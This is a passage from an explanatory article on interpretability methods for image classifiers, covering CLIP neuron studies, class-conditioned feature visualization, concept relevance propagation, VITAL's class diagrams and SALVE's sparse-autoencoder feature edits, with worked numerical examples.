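In a sample of 50 neurons from CLIP's last convolutional layer, Goh and colleagues judged 76% to be interpretable. Another 18% had several meanings but interpretable facets, and 6% remained unclear. The team based these judgements on synthetic pictures, real images and the printed words that activated each neuron. For the article's overview, they showed either the ordinary or the faceted picture, whichever illustrated the neuron better. That is reasonable for an overview, but it is not a fair test of either method.

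The team checked the meaning of one neuron, the "Donald Trump" neuron, much more thoroughly by labelling about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Among images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. The neuron also responded, though more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. An image made to maximize the neuron's activation would probably not show this pattern.

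None of this establishes what CLIP does with the neuron's output. A test on whole images shows that written text can decide CLIP's answer. With the word "iPod" printed eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP labelled the picture an iPod with 95.5% confidence. The test does not identify the neurons responsible. According to OpenAI, where the research was done, the way to get a glimpse of how CLIP classifies is to probe what each neuron affects downstream.

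### Does the class clarify the unit or replace it?

Ju and colleagues argue that class information separates the mixed meanings of a unit. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that adding a class or text score changes what is being studied, so the picture may mostly reflect the added task. Stergiou also recommends leaving classes out, so that the pictures focus on the layers that extract features.

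Some of the disagreement comes from asking different questions. The stripe detector described earlier responds equally to shirts, awnings and zebras. A picture made with "zebra" shows what the unit contributes when the network processes images of zebras, but it is a poor guide to what the unit detects in general. Three pictures, one for each class, would come close to showing both, and Ju and colleagues' use of 25 classes follows this idea.

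Even a large set of such pictures may miss a meaning that corresponds to none of the chosen classes. It can also suggest distinctions that the unit doesn't make. For example, the pictures for a unit that detects only diagonal lines might show bridge cables for one class and a fireboat's water jets for another. Someone who counted the pictures would wrongly conclude that the unit has two meanings.

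Apart from the user study, the strongest evidence for Ju and colleagues is that their images strongly activate the units. Across the penultimate layer of ResNet-18, the average activation was 32.9 after 400 steps, compared with 25.2 for the three ImageNet validation photographs that activated each unit most. The class term therefore did not entirely override the aim of activating the units.

However, high activation alone is not conclusive. In the great white shark experiment described earlier, the content of the images changed while the feature's activation stayed about the same. That experiment covered only one feature, but it is relevant to CLIP-Illusion, which uses the same kind of text score.

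Stergiou's evidence is the weakest of the three, because the example pictures come with no comparison against pictures that include a class score.

A class term can change what a picture shows, and it can also make the picture easier to read. None of the three papers tests whether people form more accurate beliefs about the unit from pictures made with the term or without it. One could test this by showing people either kind and asking them to predict the unit's activation on new photographs, as Borowski and colleagues did for ordinary visualizations. Until someone does, the safest patterns to attribute to the unit are those that appear with several different classes and remain when $\gamma$ is close to zero.

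### Measuring relevance first

The alternative is to calculate which features matter for a class before making any pictures, for example with layer-wise relevance propagation, which VITAL also uses, starting from the class score. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and a weight $w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, it receives a share of that unit's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to its contribution:

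$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

Adding up these shares gives the relevance of unit $i$. In the penultimate layer this is simply its activation times its class weight, if one ignores the constant $b_c$. For the photograph of a zebra beside a jeep, the four-feature classifier gives:

| | Stripes | Grass | Curve | Wheel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | – |
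| Relevance for "zebra" | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.72 | 0.88 |
| Relevance for "bicycle" | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.96 | 1.46 |

The curve detector is more active than the grass detector, but it contributes nothing to the zebra score. A channel with zero activation always has zero relevance, however convincing its visualization looks. In this layer, setting a channel to zero lowers the class score by exactly that channel's relevance. This is not guaranteed in earlier layers, where removing a channel can switch later ReLUs on or off.

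In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) explain a channel by showing the photographs in which it has the highest relevance for a class. This method, relevance maximization, differs from the usual practice of showing the photographs with the highest activation. A second calculation passes back only the relevance that flows through the chosen channel, which gives a heatmap of where in the photograph the channel's evidence lies.

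Ranking images by relevance can give a considerably different order from ranking them by activation. Suppose a zebra photograph activates the wheel detector at 0.9 and a bicycle photograph activates it at 0.6, so the zebra ranks first by activation. If we calculate relevance for each photograph's own class, the zebra scores −1.35 and the bicycle 1.2, so the bicycle ranks first. But for a single class and a penultimate channel with a positive weight, the rankings are the same because every activation is multiplied by the same number. Ranking by relevance is therefore most useful in earlier layers or when comparing classes.

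Relevance maximization uses the class only to select real photographs, so the class cannot add stripes or fur to an image as it can in CLIP-Illusion. However, photographs chosen for "dog" will show only what the channel does for dogs. *A Distributional View* warns more generally that picking the top examples from a finite dataset can repeatedly return the same few extreme cases.

### Watermarks and buttons

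Achtibat and colleagues used their method on a photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. A heatmap showed that VGG-16, an older ImageNet network, was using the watermark. Examples chosen by activation suggested that the channels responsible detected white strokes, and examples chosen by relevance narrowed this to white strokes in written characters.

They then set the 20 most relevant of these channels to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its four leading classes. Relevance had correctly identified channels that supported "safe", but the network still recognized the safe without them. This test covered one photograph, so it doesn't show how often watermarks determine the network's answer for other safes.

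A search in the other direction, from one of the channels to the classes that use it, found similar watermarks in photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. The same channel also helped the network recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. Deleting it would reduce the network's reliance on watermarks for some classes but remove useful evidence for others, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting the affected classes separately.

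Another group of channels shows why similar pictures can hide different roles. All four of these channels in VGG-16 become active when a photograph contains buttons or keys:

| Channels | Main pattern | Effect on "remote control" | Effect on "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | round buttons and dials | for | against |
| 357 | keyboard keys | against | for |
| 446 | between round and angular | little or none | little or none |

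Channel 446 is instead highly relevant for "typewriter keyboard". Someone who saw only what activates the four channels might treat them as a single "button" detector and miss what separates a remote control from a laptop.

A user study tested whether such explanations lead people to correct conclusions. The researchers trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around photographs. Five groups of 25 people, each shown a different kind of explanation, judged whether the border had affected the classifiers' predictions. People who saw relevance-based examples and heatmaps were right 89.1% of the time when the border mattered and 72.6% when it did not. With the next-best method, a popular kind of heatmap called Grad-CAM, people were right 74.9% and 52.6% of the time.

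Participants nevertheless rated the relevance-based explanations the least clear of the five. This is a reason for caution about the CLIP-Illusion study, which measured only which picture people found easiest to understand.

### VITAL's class diagrams

In VITAL, Görgün and colleagues calculated which three channels in ResNet-50's penultimate layer were most relevant to a class and synthesized a separate picture for each, connected to the class by an arrow. The reference patches for each picture can come from any class, so the chosen class determines which channels appear but not what their pictures look like.

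For "zebra", the channels showed stripes and fur texture. For a breed of dog, they showed legs, ears and fur of a particular colour, which could help distinguish ImageNet's many breeds. For "pineapple", they showed collections of fruit. Görgün and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting, because many training photographs of pineapples include other fruit.

The main paper supports these diagrams with relevance scores and does not intervene on the channels. As the zebra example shows, a penultimate channel's relevance directly determines how removing it would change the class score, at least under the basic rule, but not whether the decision would change. A leg detector probably supports many breeds, so removing it could lower all their scores and leave the top class unchanged. Similarly, the pineapple diagram suggests that the network uses other fruit as evidence, but not that it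 would fail to recognize a pineapple on its own. Testing that would require photographs of single pineapples, or a network with the fruit channels switched off.

The pictures seem to represent their channels fairly well. On average over 90 hidden channels, VITAL's images activated a channel slightly more than the 50 photographs that activate it most, while MACO's images activated it less.

### SALVE: editing a feature to see what changes

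Intervention is central to the method in *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025). The main experiments use a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Flovik first uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find directions in the penultimate layer, then averages each SAE feature's activation over the photographs of a class. The feature with the largest average is treated as dominant for that class. This step identifies features that are active on a class's photographs, but it does not yet show that the network depends on them.

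Next, activation maximization produces an image of the feature. The objective includes the usual intensity and total variation penalties but no class score. The image for the dominant "golf ball" feature shows round objects with a golf ball's dimpled texture.

Finally, Flovik edits the weights between the penultimate layer and the class scores:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\cdot\max\big(0,\; 1 \pm \alpha\,|c_j|\big).$$

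Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from channel $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the strength of channel $j$ in the feature's direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign suppresses the feature and the plus sign enhances it. If $\alpha = 1$ and a channel has a $c_j$ of 0.5, suppression halves its weights to every class, while a channel with a $c_j$ of 0 keeps its weights.

Suppressing the dominant "church" feature reduced accuracy for churches to almost zero and had little effect on the other nine classes. The network originally classified an image with both a church and a golf ball as "church". The classification changed to "golf ball" when Flovik either suppressed the church feature or enhanced the golf ball feature. Ten autoencoders trained from different starting points learned somewhat different features, but editing these features had consistent effects.

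Flovik also calculates how strongly one must suppress a feature before the evidence for a class disappears. Suppose one channel adds 6 to a class score and another subtracts 2, and only the first belongs to the feature, with a $c_j$ of 0.5. The score reaches zero when $6(1-0.5\alpha) = 2$, at a suppression strength of $\alpha \approx 1.33$. Flovik found that this threshold varied between classes, which suggests that some depend on their dominant feature more than others. The network may change its prediction well before the score reaches zero, because another class only needs a higher score.

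The church result is not specific to SAE features, because a different editing method that uses only one photograph's activations suppressed the class equally well. With only ten classes, each mostly tied to one feature, a picture of a dominant feature may also differ little from a class image. On CIFAR-100, classes shared more features and the edits had larger side effects. Flovik edited only the last layer, so the experiments provide no evidence about how features in earlier layers affect a class.

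Churches and tall, old-fashioned petrol pumps both activate a "tower" feature, and the photographs that activate it most would suggest that it matters for both classes. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but had little effect on churches, probably because the network can also recognize a church by other features, such as stained glass. Suppressing it also slightly raised accuracy for chain saws, while enhancing it lowered that accuracy. The feature apparently counts as evidence against a chain saw, which pictures of the feature could not have shown.
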